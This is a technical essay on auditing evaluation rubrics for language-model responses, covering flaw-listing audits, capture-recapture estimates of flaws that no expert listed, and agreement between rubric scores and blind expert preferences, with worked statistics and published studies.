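or 28% to 42%. But flaws come in groups. A response that goes wrong in a way the rubric's writer never imagined will often contain several related flaws, all uncaught. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if flaws in the same response are no more alike than flaws in different ones, and 1 if each response's flaws are either all caught or all uncaught. With an average of *m* flaws per response and an intraclass correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by roughly

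$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 4.5 flaws per response and a correlation of 0.2 between flaws in the same response, the design effect is 1.7, so the 180 flaws carry about as much information as 106 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of √1.7, to about 9 points either side, or 26% to 44%.

An auditor can avoid assuming a correlation of 0.2 by drawing 40 responses from the sample at random, with replacement, recalculating the share, and repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Hasanbeig and colleagues resample whole tasks, which is better when several responses share a prompt and therefore a rubric.

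The 50% for severe flaws is much less certain because there are only 30 of them. Its interval is about 18 points either side, or 32% to 68%, even before accounting for clustering. The rubric misses 32% of the other 150 flaws, and the difference of 18 points has an interval from about −1 to 37, so the auditor can't quite rule out that the rubric catches severe flaws as often as the rest. Reducing the margin for severe flaws to 10 points would take about 96 severe flaws, or some 128 responses at the same rate.

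These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in matching flaws to criteria. If the matchers mislabel one in ten caught flaws as uncaught and one in ten uncaught flaws as caught, a true uncaught share of 35% will be measured as 38% on average. Reading more responses narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error.

### Two meanings of "caught"

So far a flaw counts as caught if some criterion, correctly applied, would penalize it. That is a statement about the rubric. The auditor can also ask whether the actual grader lowered the score because of the flaw, which is a statement about the rubric and the grader together. An audit should keep both counts. In the example they might look like this:

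| | Grader lowered the score for it | Grader did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion, correctly applied, would penalize the flaw | 94 | 23 | 117 |
| No criterion would | 4 | 59 | 63 |
| Total | 98 | 82 | 180 |

The uncaught share is 35% for the rubric and 82/180, or 46%, for the rubric and grader together. The gap of 19 flaws is the net result of two kinds of grader error. The grader missed 23 flaws that the rubric covers and deducted points for 4 that the rubric doesn't. In another audit, these errors could cancel out, and the shares would be equal even though the grader was unreliable.

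Graders make both kinds of error. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of model judges overlooking explicit requirements and adding ones that the rubric doesn't contain. In one case, a criterion asked for similar software tests to be combined, and GPT-5.4 accepted the work because some of them had been, ignoring others that still repeated one another.

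The 59 flaws in the table need new criteria, and the 23 need a better grader or clearer wording. With the 4, the grader reached a sensible result for a reason that isn't in the rubric, so another grader may not reach it.

It can be hard to tell why a grader lowered a score. It helps to have the grader cite evidence for every verdict, as Hasanbeig and colleagues do. Another way is to correct only the suspected flaw and grade the response again. One regrading is not enough, because the verdict may change even if the response doesn't. When Hasanbeig and colleagues graded 242 of GPT-6 Astra's spreadsheets three times with the same rubrics, the pass-or-fail verdict changed for 9.1% of them.

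A grader can also catch flaws just by being harsh. Everything on the experts' list is a flaw, so a grader that marked every criterion as failed would catch everything the rubric covers, and perhaps more. The catch rate alone can therefore be misleading. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested a model on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked which answers are faithful to their sources and which contain invented material. Without a checklist, the model caught 88.1% of the answers with invented material and passed 80.6% of the faithful ones. With ten generic checks, it caught 95.0% but passed only 41.2% of the faithful answers. In another of the paper's experiments, a generated rubric that did no better than chance was more accurate than a hand-written one whenever more than 80% of the test set was flawed, and in a flaw-listing audit 100% of the items are flaws.

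The auditor should therefore report a false-alarm rate alongside the count of flaws the grader caught. The auditor can get this rate from the same material by counting the grader's deductions that match no flaw on the experts' lists. Some of these deductions will be for real flaws that the experts missed, so an expert should check a sample.

### Cases where the definition is unclear

Adding the criterion "the response is accurate" to a rubric would sharply cut the share of flaws that no criterion catches, because in principle it penalizes every factual error, including the invented law in the tenant's response or a wrong deadline. But it doesn't tell the grader what to check. *C2* (2026), a method for training models to write rubrics, distinguishes missing criteria from vague ones. The researchers labeled 80 rubrics from an untrained model and 80 from a trained one, without knowing which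 model had written which. They used the label "missing key constraints" for rubrics that omitted something the prompt required (17 of 80 for the untrained model and 8 of 80 for the trained one) and "ambiguous" for rubrics that relied solely on questions like "Is it accurate?"

*When Rubrics Fail* describes a trade-off between coverage and specificity. Generic criteria can cover points that are hard to specify, but grading them depends more on the grader's knowledge and gives noisier verdicts. A reasonable rule is to label a flaw as partly covered if only a generic criterion applies to it, then check how often the grader lowers the score for such flaws. If it rarely does, the criterion adds little coverage in practice.

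Because a general criterion is either met or not, a response with five factual errors loses the same points as a response with one, and correcting four of the five wouldn't change its score. The definition above still counts all five as caught, since each would fail the criterion by itself. It makes sense to report how many flaws are caught only by a criterion that another flaw has already failed, especially if the rubric will serve as a training reward.

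Conversely, a flaw can fall under two criteria. If the tenant rubric had both "is accurate" and "cites only real law", the invented law would violate both. It would still count as one flaw, and an auditor who counted pairs of flaws and criteria would overstate coverage. The flaw does lower the score twice, which is why Akyürek and colleagues don't allow overlapping criteria, and why *APTER* (2026), another method for generating rubrics, has a model search for criteria that test the same thing. In an audit, this is a problem with the weights rather than coverage. Overlap can even help, since a grader that misses the flaw under one criterion may notice it under the other.

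Matters of taste are harder to settle. One lawyer may find the advice to the tenant too informal, while another prefers it that way. Rubric writers leave such preferences out on purpose, so a list full of them would make a good rubric look incomplete. The auditor can show each flaw to a second expert, who also hasn't seen the rubric, and drop it if that expert disagrees. This works only if the second expert can distinguish flaws they hadn't noticed from those they don't consider flaws. Otherwise the auditor would also drop the invented law whenever only one of the lawyers had recognized it as invented. The uncaught share is worth reporting both with and without the disputed flaws. If 20 of the 180 flaws were disputed and the rubric missed 14 of them, dropping them would lower the share from 35% to 49/160, or 31%.

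A flaw can be more than a matter of taste even if nobody can turn it into a good criterion. The clinicians who wrote criteria for the AI agent in health records found it hard to capture patients' emotions, and one complained that the criteria for treatment plans were too generic for some situations. If experts agree that a response handled such things badly, it has a flaw that the rubric misses.

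Omissions are hard to count because an expert could list them endlessly. It helps to have experts list an omission only if the person who asked the question would be worse off without the information, and to group omissions as strictly as other flaws. Rubrics probably catch omissions more easily than errors, because most of their criteria are presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, rather than absence criteria, which penalize an error or excess.

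The overall uncaught share can therefore change with the mix of flaws that experts list. Suppose that 80 of the 180 flaws were omissions, 12 of them (15%) uncaught, and the other 100 were errors or excess, 51 of them (51%) uncaught. The overall share would be 63/180, or 35%. If the experts had listed half as many omissions, with the same share uncaught, it would be 57/140, or 41%, for the same rubric and responses. It is safer to publish separate figures for omissions and for other flaws.

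### The closest published studies

Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected naturally occurring flaws in a model's output, but they had no rubric to match them against. Two other studies come close to the audit. One learns a rubric from experts' comments, and the other defines incompleteness by comparing responses.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from the comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a text, which are much like a list of flaws from someone who has never seen a rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a rubric from these comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer said about a passage. The same model scores each prediction from 0 to 10. Where a prediction misses the reviewer's concern, the model revises the rubric by adding, splitting or clarifying criteria. It does this for ten rounds.

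Across nine tasks, the average score on texts the method had not seen was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after revision. Only two of the tasks use comments from real reviewers, and the gains there are small. For student research proposals, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.21 to 3.42, but the score without a rubric had a standard deviation of 0.57 between runs. One reviewer commented on all the proposals, and the final test used 43 comments on three of them. For essays, the score rose from 7.98 to 8.54 to 8.71. In the other seven tasks, a model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, so it isn't surprising that a rubric could explain them.

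The rubric for research proposals nevertheless shows what an audit might find. Its first draft had five criteria, covering missing citations, unscientific tone, vague research questions, unexplained theory and thin methods. The revised version had nine, including new ones for misplaced content, unclear wording and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The model had drafted the first version from the same reviewer's comments but left these out, so an auditor who matched the comments to that draft would have found several kinds of flaw that no criterion covered.

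Yoshida and colleagues also measured coverage directly in six of the constructed tasks by asking a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how well the learned rubric covered the important criteria in the original. The average rose from 8.07 to 9.24. More than half of that rise came from the health task, which went from 3.00 to 6.80, and four of the six tasks started at about 9 or higher. A model had generated the comments from the original rubric, so the rating measures how much of a known rubric the method can recover from such comments, not how much of a real reviewer's judgment it captures.

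The prediction score doesn't measure coverage, because the model can predict comments without relying on a criterion. On the essays, it scored 7.98 with no rubric. The researchers have the model cite the criteria it used for each comment, so an auditor could count the comments for which it found none, but they don't report that count.

Hasanbeig and colleagues, who don't use expert comments, call a rubric incomplete if attempts at the same task "differ materially on some axis that no criterion addresses". In their example, a user asks for a Total column in a sales workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, the totals are right, and no other sheet has changed. One attempt fills the column with formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when the user edits the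 sales figures. Comparing the two attempts makes this gap obvious, though someone who reads only the rubric could easily miss it.

They tested the idea on SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheets with reference solutions. Attempts from three model families led to revised rubrics on 27 of the tasks in the comparison. On those tasks, the share of the benchmark's required corrections that the rubrics covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6% (the interval for the gain is 3.6 to 17.7 points). Revisions based on a single attempt did not improve coverage, which went from 39.1% to 35.9%. This supports sampling from more than one model, at least for finding gaps, but a model wrote the list of required corrections and nobody checked it by hand.

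The paper's main comparison is less relevant to coverage than it seems. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of 312 wrong spreadsheets, and the simpler rubrics passed 42.6%. However, the model that wrote RubricCraft's rubrics could see how the reference solution differed from the original workbook, and the model that wrote the simpler ones could not. RubricCraft's rubrics did about as well before any revision. The simpler rubrics were almost five times as long and covered more of the required corrections (57% against 46%), yet they let more wrong work through. This is a good reason for an audit to keep both meanings of "caught", covering a flaw and rejecting work that has it.

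Comparing attempts cannot reveal a mistake that they all make, and some of the revisions changed a rubric so that it accepted such a mistake. An expert can list a shared mistake after reading a single response, which is the main advantage of the flaw-listing audit over comparing attempts. But experts also make errors, including in their references. Hasanbeig and colleagues had model reviewers examine 19 tasks on which only the varied attempts had led to a revision, and the reviewers judged the benchmark's own reference solution wrong on 11. If several independent models all do something that an expert lists as a flaw, another expert should check the entry before it counts against the rubric.

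## Estimating the flaws that no expert listed

Every uncaught share so far is a fraction of the flaws the experts listed, and experts miss flaws. If the housing lawyer had taken the invented section of law for a real one, the audit would have counted three flaws instead of four. We can't count unlisted flaws directly, but when two experts have read the same responses independently, the overlap between their lists gives some idea of how many flaws they both missed. Less overlap suggests that they missed more.

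### From animal counts to software inspections

Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch *n*₁ animals, mark them and release them. Later they catch *n*₂ animals and find that *m* of these carry a mark. If every animal is equally likely to end up in the second catch, the marked share of that catch should be about the same as the marked share of the whole population, *N*:

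$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions other uses, including estimating how many faults a large codebase has or how many academic articles exist on a topic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the software use to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting fake defects in a program and seeing what share of them the testers found. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than real ones. In 1973 Basin replaced them with a second tester, so that the defects the first tester found served as the marked animals. In 1993 Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections, in which several people search a design document separately before they meet. They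 didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors about the estimates, which the inspectors thought seemed plausible.

In a flaw-listing audit, the flaws on the first expert's list correspond to the marked animals. The auditor only has to record who listed each flaw before merging duplicates.

### What the unseen flaws do to the uncaught share

Suppose two experts list 60 and 50 flaws in the same set of responses, with 30 in common. Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 distinct flaws. The estimated total is 60 × 50/30 = 100, so about 20 flaws are on neither list.

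Suppose also that no criterion penalizes 28 of the 80, an uncaught share of 35%. The rubric might catch all 20 of the unseen flaws, and the true share would then be 28/100, or 28%. If it catches none of them, the true share is 48/100, or 48%. In general, if the experts found *D* flaws and *K* of them are uncaught, the true share *U* satisfies

$$\frac{K}{N} \;\le\; U \;\le\; \frac{K + (N - D)}{N}$$

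The auditor can roughly estimate where the true share lies in this range by comparing the flaws both experts listed with those only one listed. Suppose 6 of the 30 shared flaws are uncaught (20%), compared with 22 of the 50 that only one expert listed (44%). The unseen flaws are probably more like the second group, because they too are hard to notice. If 44% of them are uncaught, the overall share is about 37%. This is an extrapolation, but it seems safer than assuming that the 35% rate among listed flaws also applies to unseen ones.

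A standard approximation gives the estimate of 100 a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 115. With 115 flaws, the true uncaught share could be from 24% to 55%. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting such intervals rather than a single number. But these intervals account only for chance, and the formula's assumptions are a bigger source of error.

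### Why the estimate is usually too low

The method assumes that the population of flaws does not change between the two catches. This holds automatically because both experts read the same responses, so the estimate covers only the flaws in those responses.

The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to see, which is rarely true. Suppose the responses contain 150 flaws, 50 of them obvious and 100 subtle. The first expert finds 45 obvious flaws and 15 subtle ones, and the second finds 30 and 20. If they work independently, they should share about 27 of the obvious flaws and 3 of the subtle ones. The lists then have 60 and 50 entries with 30 in common, as before, and the formula still gives 100. This estimate is too low because most of the overlap comes from obvious flaws, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

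The experts also have to work independently. If they discuss the responses, or learned to look for the same things, they will list more of the same flaws. With 40 in common instead of 30, the estimate falls to 75, although the responses haven't changed. Giving both experts the same inventory of error types probably has a similar effect, so it makes sense to base the estimate on the flaws they listed before seeing it. The estimate will be too high if the experts specialize in different kinds of flaws. If one looks mainly for legal mistakes and the other for poor explanations, they might have only 15 flaws in common, and the estimate would be 200.

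Errors in the lists can also push the estimate up. If the auditor fails to notice that six pairs of entries describe the same flaw, the overlap drops to 24 and the estimate rises to 125. Entries that aren't really flaws inflate the estimate more. If each list has ten of them and none match, the real lists have 50 and 40 flaws with 30 in common, which gives 67 instead of 100. Such entries can be common. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 error marks from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task and judged only 45.3% of them correct. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries, and their marks agreed with an F1 of only 0.20, or 0.34 on a second measure. Some of that disagreement may come from marking the same error in different places, so these figures shouldn't be used directly in the formula.

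Briand and colleagues tested the combined effect of these problems using data from NASA experiments in which professionals read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team from the six to eight people who had read each document, estimated the number of defects from each team's lists, and compared the estimates with the true number. The table gives the median error of three estimators.

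| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance of detection for every defect and inspector | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ, defects don't | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ, inspectors don't (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

The two-expert formula makes the assumptions in the second row. If the estimate of 100 flaws were 45% too low, the true total would be about 182, and the uncaught share could lie anywhere between 15% and 71%. Briand and colleagues tried to correct for the typical error by scaling every estimate up, but this didn't work. For two inspectors, the correction for the second estimator tripled the variance. The corrected estimates were still too low for documents whose defects had been badly undercounted, and were now too high for others.

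These results come from requirements documents, so the size of the error may differ for a model's answers, but the direction is probably the same. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimation to assumptions that inspections don't meet.

### Flaws that neither expert could have found

An estimate based on the overlap between two experts' lists can account for flaws that each expert was unlikely to notice, but not for flaws that neither could have noticed, because those don't affect the lists or their overlap.

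An audit underestimates the share of flaws that a rubric misses when the auditors have the same blind spots as the people who wrote the rubric, because the same flaws are missing from both the list and the rubric. Shared training is one cause. If lawyers wrote the tenant rubric and other lawyers audit it, both groups may overlook instructions that a tenant without legal training couldn't follow, and adding more lawyers wouldn't help. Suppose the responses contain 40 such flaws in addition to the 100 estimated, and the rubric catches none of them. The true uncaught share is then between 49% and 63%, while the audit reports 28% to 48%.

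People in different professions can list very different errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected 34 error labels from the developer and 35 from the domain experts, with 20 in common. For these counts, the formula gives about 60 kinds of error, 11 more than the two sides found between them.

Other flaws appear only when someone checks. A reader may find the invented housing law plausible until they look it up, and a program that seems correct may crash when it runs. *Real-World Summarization* gives annotators a separate category for "non-checkable" errors. Checking can also remove entries from the list. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge claims in summaries that the source text didn't support. For one model, 7.8% of summaries were unfaithful to the source but factually correct.

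### Remedies and what they cost

A third expert adds 12 hours to an audit of 40 responses, at the 18 minutes per response assumed earlier. Briand and colleagues consider estimates from fewer than four inspectors too inaccurate for practical use, and four would need 48 hours in total. They recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to see than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife, though few projects had used the method in practice.

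With three or more experts, the auditor can also use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao. It needs only the number of distinct flaws found, *S*, the number that exactly one expert listed, *f*₁, and the number that exactly two listed, *f*₂. In one common version,

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1(f_1 - 1)}{2(f_2 + 1)}$$

When many flaws are listed by only one expert and few by two, there are probably many more that no expert listed. Suppose a third expert reads the responses with 150 flaws and lists 55, of which 12 are new. There are now 92 distinct flaws, 41 listed by one expert, 29 by two and 22 by all three. The estimate is 92 + (41 × 40)/(2 × 30), or about 119. That is closer to 150 than the first estimate but still too low, as expected, because the formula estimates the smallest total consistent with the counts. With few inspectors, the estimate can also be far too high. Briand and colleagues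 found that Chao's estimators were especially prone to extreme overestimates, and in their trials with three inspectors one estimate was 15 times the true number.

Grouping flaws by how visible they are requires no extra expert reviews. In the same example, the two-expert formula gives 45 × 30/27 = 50 for the obvious flaws and 15 × 20/3 = 100 for the subtle ones, and both match the true totals. But the estimate for subtle flaws depends on only three that both experts found. If they had both found two, it would be 150, and if they had both found four, it would be 75. The auditor also has to sort the flaws sensibly. Wohlin and colleagues sorted defects by how many inspectors had found them. According to Briand and colleagues, one version of this rule still underestimated the total and another overestimated it.

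Experts from another specialty are the best protection against shared blind spots, but two experts with different specialties will list few of the same flaws, so the estimate of unseen flaws will be too high. A better approach is to recruit two experts from each specialty, estimate the unseen flaws within each pair, and then merge the lists, though this requires twice as many experts.

Before computing the estimate, the auditor can run all code and look up every citation to find flaws that reading can't reveal, and report these separately. Treating a checking tool as another expert would be a mistake, because it finds one kind of flaw almost every time and others never. A language model can serve as an inexpensive extra reader. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, the model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped only 24% with the human marks, so models may notice errors that people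 miss. But the researchers judged only about half of the models' marks correct, so an expert would have to check each one.

### Pooled fact lists and saturation

Researchers who evaluate summaries and search systems have a similar problem, because no one person's list of the facts that belong in an answer is complete. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, start from the premise that no single best summary exists. Their pyramid method has several people summarize the same documents, breaks the summaries into units of content, and weights each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. In nugget pooling, a similar method from information retrieval, assessors collect short facts, or nuggets, from the answers of many systems and merge them into one list.

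Such a list is saturated when new sources add almost nothing to it. Van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of one text in *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, and later, in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, they used sets of 20 and 50 summaries to estimate how many a stable evaluation needs. Flaw-listing audits have far fewer sources. In the example, the three experts add 60, 20 and 12 new flaws, so the list is still growing, and 58 flaws remain unseen. The auditor should average the additions over every order of the experts, since whoever comes first adds the most. If the list stops growing, that shows only that more experts of the same kind would find few new flaws.

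An audit shouldn't weight flaws by how many experts list them, though, the way the pyramid method weights facts by how many summaries include them. Appearing in most people's summaries is a reasonable sign that a fact matters. But the number of experts who list a flaw mostly reflects how easy it is to see, and the invented law harms the tenant just as much if only one lawyer spots it.

### Use with rubrics for language models

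No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many criteria are missing from a rubric for language models. The nearest application is to prompts. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected short prompt fragments that measurably improve a model's performance. The fragments came from the web, a language model's suggestions and prompts produced by an optimizer. They then used Chao's estimator to estimate how many fragments they had not yet found. They note that the draws were not fully independent and that the estimate covers only fragments their sources could eventually produce. Likewise, an estimate based on experts' lists would cover only the flaws those experts could eventually list.

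Rubric researchers already collect some of the data such an estimate needs. Aich and colleagues have GPT-5.5 simulate five experts who independently propose objectives for a task, then merge the proposals into one list. Counting how many simulated experts proposed each objective would supply the numbers for Chao's formula, but because one model simulates all five, the overlap would largely measure how consistent the model is with itself. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports the share of criteria missed, which is one minus rubric recall and so depends on the reference in the same way. Tkachenko and colleagues look for gaps directly instead of estimating their number. Their system generates responses meant to satisfy the current rubric, independently identifies their defects, and turns these into new criteria.

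An auditor might not need to know how many flaws remain unseen if the next response is unlikely to contain a new one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Developers can check the bound after every test and stop when it is low enough without invalidating the guarantee. They can count a failure as new if none of the fixes they have already made would address it. An auditor could treat a rubric's criteria as the fixes, adding one after each uncaught flaw until the bound on the probability that the next response contains a flaw no criterion penalizes falls below, say, 5%. The guarantee would hold only for the model tested and for prompts like those sampled, and only if the experts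 recognize flaws when they see them.

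## Checking rubric scores against blind expert preferences

Experts can't always say why they prefer one response to another, so a list of flaws leaves out some of their reasons, and a rubric may leave out the same ones. In a blind preference test, experts see two responses to the same prompt, without the rubric, scores or model names, and only have to pick the better one. The auditor then counts how often the response they picked also has the higher rubric score.

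### Ties, margins and the choice of pairs

With *n* pairs, the usual measure of agreement is

$$A = \frac{(\text{pairs where the preferred response scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{pairs with equal scores})}{n}$$

A score unrelated to experts' preferences gets about 0.5. The two responses to the tenant both score 11/12, so the pair counts as half, which is what a random guess would average. But the housing lawyer would surely prefer the response without the invented law.

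Reporting ties separately helps distinguish rubrics that have the same agreement. Suppose one rubric ties on 40 of 100 pairs and matches the experts' preference on the other 60, while a second never ties and matches it on 80. If a tie counts as half a match, both have an agreement of 0.8. The first never contradicts the experts but often gives both responses the same score, which suggests missing criteria. The second contradicts them on 20 pairs, and those disagreements could have any of the four causes of a wrong score.

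Researchers differ in how they treat tied rubric scores. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics for long research reports. They gave a rubric a positive reward only if the report that experts preferred scored higher than the other, so a tie counted as a failure.

The agreement rate also doesn't reflect how far apart the two scores are. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5, although the smaller lead might vanish if the grader ran again. An auditor can group the pairs by score difference and check that agreement rises with it. Lv and colleagues report a paired Cohen's *d*, the average lead of the preferred report divided by the standard deviation of the leads. For a general rubric used for every question, *d* was 0.192. If the leads were normally distributed, the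 preferred report would score higher in about 58% of pairs, but it did so in only 48.78%. Counting ties as failures would explain the gap, as would a few very large leads. For the best learned rubrics, *d* was 0.376, which implies 65% under the same assumption, and the observed figure was 65.68%.

The choice of pairs also affects the agreement rate. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because pairs that anyone could tell apart are a weak test of a rubric. Agreement on these closer pairs will be lower than on a mix of good and bad reports, so agreement rates from studies that choose pairs differently aren't comparable. If the rubric will serve as a training reward, each pair should be two responses from one model to the same prompt, since training compares responses of that kind.

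### Ranking systems and judging single answers

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2026) ran a preference test on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write reports on computer science questions. A language model rates each report on four measures, and the overall score is their average. Answer recall is the share of the rubric's required content that the report includes, and the other three measures concern relevance and citations. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set of three, and the rankings produced 600 pairs.

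The researchers compared the scores with the experts' rankings using Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Averages for each system | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Averages for each system, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that preference tests suit comparisons of whole systems but are a poor check on scores for single reports. The system-level figures are fragile, though. Six systems make only 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes τ by about 0.13. The researchers also excluded Elicit, a commercial research assistant, after noticing that the experts ranked its reports lower than the benchmark did. They suspect that converting all reports to one format, which they did to hide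 the reports' origin, made Elicit's look worse.

Averaging scores across prompts raises agreement because errors that vary from report to report cancel out, but errors that consistently favour one system remain. A rubric without a criterion against invented law will overrate the system that invents the most law, however many prompts the auditor adds. If all the systems invent law equally often, the rubric can rank them correctly and still miss every instance, so high agreement on systems does not show that the rubric covers most flaws.

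For single reports, the benchmark's overall score matched an expert's verdict in 51.6% of pairs, and the two experts matched each other in 55.0%. These figures look low partly because each pair has three possible verdicts, including a tie, so random guessing would match about a third of the time. The researchers report that agreement between experts rises to 82.9% when pairs that only one expert called a tie get half credit. That can't be right as described, because even half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%. They probably gave those pairs full credit.

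### The noise ceiling

Experts disagree, so no score can match all their choices. The highest agreement any score could reach is called the noise ceiling, and it is easy to set too low. Lv and colleagues had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers call this figure a "practical upper bound" for a model trained on these judgments. Their best rubrics reached 65.68%, so they conclude that they have closed most of the gap.

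But two experts can disagree because either of them departs from the view they mostly share, whereas a perfect score would never depart from it. Suppose each pair has an underlying preference that each expert matches with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both match it or both miss it:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With *a* = 0.714, *p* is (1 + √0.428)/2, or about 0.83. A score that always matched the underlying preference would agree with a single expert about 83% of the time.

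Lv and colleagues test their rubrics against the majority vote of the three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's vote. Under these assumptions, the majority matches the underlying preference with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 92%, which is the ceiling for their test. The rubrics agree with the majority in 65.68% of pairs, which is about 37% of the way from chance (50%) to that ceiling, compared with 73% of the way from chance to 71.4%. If the rubrics' errors are independent of the experts', this agreement implies that the rubrics match the underlying preference in about 69% of pairs.

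The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that every expert would make the same choice on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. Two experts would again agree 71.4% of the time, but a perfect score could do no better than 71.4%. The researchers' bound holds only in this case. In intermediate cases, the ceiling for their test is between 71% and 92%. Agreement was higher in law than in the arts (a kappa of 0.503 against 0.348), so the pairs vary in difficulty and the ceiling must be below 92%.

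Three votes per pair can't settle where it lies, because 57% of pairs would be unanimous under both assumptions. With five votes, about 20% of pairs would split three to two if all pairs were equally hard, and about 36% would in the coin-toss case. An auditor could collect five votes on a few hundred pairs and compare the share of three-to-two splits with these figures.

Scores sometimes agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Hwang and colleagues list the published figures for similar benchmarks. On one of them, DeepResearch Bench, the scores agreed with human preferences 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time.

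The ceiling limits how well a score can predict preferences, which can differ from quality. If all the experts tend to prefer longer reports, they will agree with one another more often, and the "underlying preference" will include that tendency. A score that rewards length could then come closer to the ceiling than one that measures quality perfectly.

### JudgmentBench

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared rubric scores and preferences, using an order of quality they had built themselves. They took 30 legal tasks from a benchmark by Harvey, a legal AI company, along with the rubrics legal experts had written for it. Sixteen tasks concern transactions, such as drafting a closing checklist, and fourteen concern litigation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 responses to each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompts for the three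 levels differed only in how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance they required.

Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, evaluated the responses. Eleven worked at two large US law firms and the rest came through the data company Snorkel AI. For each task, a lawyer either scored three responses with the rubric, one from each level, or compared the three in pairs, but never did both. The study produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

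| | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of single comparisons that favour the intended better response | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations pool all the lawyers' judgments on a task, which explains much of the contrast between 0.908 and 0.669. Each comparison of two levels on a task has 17 judgments on average. If each judgment were right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled preferences actually ordered the levels correctly in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on which two levels were compared, while pooled rubric scores did so in 53% to 60%. The win rates are a better measure of how informative a single judgment is. They differ by 0.127, with an interval from 0.067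 to 0.186, so the advantage of preferences is probably real but much smaller than the correlations suggest.

These judgments also fit the formula for the noise ceiling. If lawyers pick the response intended to be better 66.9% of the time and err independently, two of them should agree in 55.7% of cases, and they agreed in 55.3%.

The main caveat is that the response intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so always picking the longer response would have recovered the intended order more accurately than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent response and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers preferred the excellent response in 70.3% of these comparisons before the reversal and in 43.7%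 after it.

To separate the two effects, let *L* be the contribution of length and *Q* the contribution of everything else:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the preference advantage over chance. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have picked the excellent response about 57% of the time. That is not far from the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures cover different sets of comparisons, and nobody rescored the lengthened responses with the rubrics. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage left after removing length could be from 6% to 57%.

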